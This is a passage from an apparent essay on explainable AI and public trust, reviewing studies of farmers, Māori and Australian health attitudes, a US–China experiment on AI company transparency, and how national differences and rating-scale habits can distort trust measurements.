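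*Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (2025) surveyed 40 dairy farmers in Germany and interviewed eight of them. It asked separately how much detail they wanted in technical explanations, such as those for feed recommendations, and in explanations of data privacy. The privacy question matters because many farmers fear that the authorities will access their data or that companies will profit from it without their consent. A feature attribution could show a farmer exactly why the system recommended more protein for his cows without showing who else would have access to his milk production data.

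People may not know what explanations they want from an AI system until they use it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes developers who had built a model to predict the risk of cerebral palsy from videos of infants, and who asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust it. The clinicians found this hard to answer in the abstract, and because they often had real patients on their minds, they saw the exercise as an interruption. The developers then considered putting the system into the clinic and noting what clinicians asked, though they risked losing the clinicians' trust if they had no good answers ready. The same difficulty affects any survey that asks people about explanations of AI they have never used.

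*Perceptions Toward Using Artificial Intelligence and Technology for Asthma Attack Risk Prediction*, a New Zealand study of Māori views, had 20 participants. Nine were neutral about using AI to predict asthma attacks, six were positive and about a quarter were negative. Many said they needed more information about AI and technology, which is a broader request than asking which factors led to a particular prediction. Three of the four themes in their answers concerned what might affect whether Māori would use such tools. Although the researchers had asked about software, the fourth theme was participants' experience of the health care system that would use it.

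That response makes sense if the institution has a bad record. The review *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* reports that health services particularly need to be transparent with Indigenous peoples because of historical injustices and well-founded scepticism. A patient whose relatives received poor care may wonder whether the hospital will treat her fairly after the model has made its prediction, and she cannot learn that from even an accurate list of the factors the model used.

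*An example of governance for AI in health services* describes how one New Zealand health service tries to address such concerns before it adopts a system, by having a governance group review each proposal. A patient survey had shown a need for openness about which projects use people's pooled data, so the group and the service proposing the system share responsibility for telling the public. The group treats Māori data as a *taonga*, or treasure, that requires Māori governance and partnership. It asks whether Māori clinicians, patients, developers and communities are helping to develop the system, and it considers collective as well as individual benefits. The review therefore covers what a system is for and who is responsible for it, which explanations of single decisions usually leave out. It also gives a community some influence over the values in the system, whereas Teresa learned about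 her lender's values only when she was refused.

Concern about institutions extends beyond Indigenous people. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, most participants in eight Australian discussion groups ended up somewhat in favour of AI in health care, though not for every use. A less supportive minority worried that it would be introduced without the controls needed to prevent harm to patients. Another minority was more supportive because they felt strongly that it would benefit patients on balance. Both minorities were judging how well other people would introduce the technology, and they could not have learned this from a better explanation of how a model reaches its output.

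### An open company and a vague one

In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) tested this broader kind of information in the United States and China. Participants read a blog post from an invented AI company. One version described the company's training data and the known limitations of its product, linked to user forums, and mentioned an independent ethics board and ways to appeal. The other praised the product and made vague promises. The detailed post was more like a design document than an explanation of a decision, because it described the company's practices rather than any particular output.

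The outcome was "readiness", which includes understanding what the product is for, feeling able to use it and being open to learning more. Readiness differs from trust, since a person can be ready to use a product and still doubt its answers. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7, and the last row adds up the effects that Xu and Dong estimated separately.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
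| Participants | 270 | 275 |
| Average age | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 53.6% | 92.7% |
| Transparency rating of the vague post | 4.54 | 3.96 |
| Transparency rating of the detailed post | 5.86 | 5.87 |
| Increase in readiness from the detailed post | 0.66 | 1.42 |

The effect of openness was twice as large in the Chinese sample, but Xu and Dong warn against comparing the sizes of the effects because that sample was not representative. The Chinese participants were also much younger and more educated. Both groups found the detailed post equally transparent, but the Chinese participants rated the vague one lower, so some of the larger effect may come from a stronger dislike of empty promises.

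In both countries, the increase in readiness was associated with feeling well informed and with seeing the company as accountable. Feeling invited to participate made no significant difference. This fits the interest in responsibility that people showed in New Zealand and Australia, and Xu and Dong cite surveys from 2025 in which the public expected technology companies to take a leading role in developing AI responsibly. However, the detailed post differed from the vague one in all three respects, and people who liked the company may have rated it highly on everything, so the experiment cannot show which part of the post mattered. To find out, researchers would have to test the ethics board, the forums and the facts about training data in separate versions of the post.

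Xu and Dong also asked participants how far they held businesses responsible for governing AI. The more responsibility Americans assigned to businesses, the less the detailed post did to make them feel informed, with the effect shrinking by 0.47 points for each additional point on the responsibility scale. Xu and Dong found no significant relationship in China, and they suggest that people there may leave it to the state to hold companies responsible.

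The belief may still have mattered in China. The Chinese estimate was an increase of 0.61 points, which was larger than the American estimate and in the opposite direction, but too imprecise to be significant by itself. The two estimates differ by 1.08 points, about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, so the two samples probably did react differently. Political institutions could be the reason, but so could the 14-year difference in average age between the samples.

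### What differences in national trust can mean

A survey of how much people in two countries trust AI cannot show whether explanations work differently in each country, because it does not compare ratings with and without an explanation. For instance, Said and colleagues found that Koreans trusted AI more than Germans did, but that finding alone does not show whether explanations help Koreans more, Germans more or neither.

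Differences in trust in institutions could make average trust in AI differ between countries, and make explanations seem to work differently. Suppose that in two countries, people who trust their health service rate a hospital's AI at 7 out of 10, and people who don't rate it at 4. If 80% trust the service in the first country and 40% in the second, the average ratings are 6.4 and 5.2. Suppose the hospitals then add an explanation. People who trust the service believe it and raise their rating by one point, while the rest think the hospital is hiding something and don't change theirs. The average rises by 0.8 in the first country and 0.4 in the second.

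As with the page about the hospital assistant's values, the gap comes from the mix of opinions in each country, and researchers could detect this by asking about the health service beforehand. If patients in the second country dislike the style of the explanation, the hospital could rewrite it. If they don't believe the hospital, it might do better to have an independent body check its explanations, or to let patients appeal to someone outside the hospital.

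Experience with AI is another possible cause. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh trusted the app partly because their experience with thermometers and blood pressure monitors had given them no reason to expect mistakes. People who have seen a chatbot invent a court case will probably be more cautious, wherever they live. Experience can change within months, while culture is relatively stable, so researchers could help distinguish their effects by surveying the same people repeatedly. If trust fell soon after people began using AI at work, experience would be the more likely cause. Knowledge of AI is a poor measure of experience with it. The American and Chinese participants in Xu and Dong's experiment had similar average scores on a ten-question quiz about AI (7.73 and 7.26), but they may have had very different experiences with it.

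People may also use rating scales differently. If respondents in one country tend to agree with whatever statement they read, their trust ratings will be too high by about the same amount with and without an explanation. The tendency then distorts the level of trust but mostly cancels out when researchers calculate the change. A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale is more troublesome because it shrinks both. Suppose people on a seven-point scale report only 60% of the distance between their real opinion and the midpoint:

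reported trust = 4 + 0.6 × (real trust − 4)

Suppose people in one country report less trust than they feel, and an explanation that raises their real trust from 5 to 6 raises their reported trust from 4.6 to 5.2. In a country where people report their opinions exactly, the same explanation would seem to work much better, because reported trust would rise by 1 instead of 0.6. Measuring reliance instead of stated trust would avoid this problem.

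*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of Africans with a professional or educational interest in AI, has some useful safeguards. It includes statements expressing both fear of AI and optimism about it, so respondents who agree with everything would contradict themselves. Respondents also describe in their own words what trust means to them, and say how far they would trust AI in specific situations, such as a national hospital treating a relative's life-threatening disease.

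This survey covers "explicability" and seven other qualities, including accuracy, security, accountability and fairness. The answers can show how much people say they value explanations compared with the other qualities, but not whether an explanation would change their trust.

The survey's designers drew on observations from southern Africa, where some research ethics protocols require a community's consent before an individual's. A hospital that followed the same order with AI would have to explain its system to the community before any patient received a decision. Because there would be no individual result to explain yet, people could ask only about matters such as the system's purpose, its rules and who would be responsible for its mistakes.
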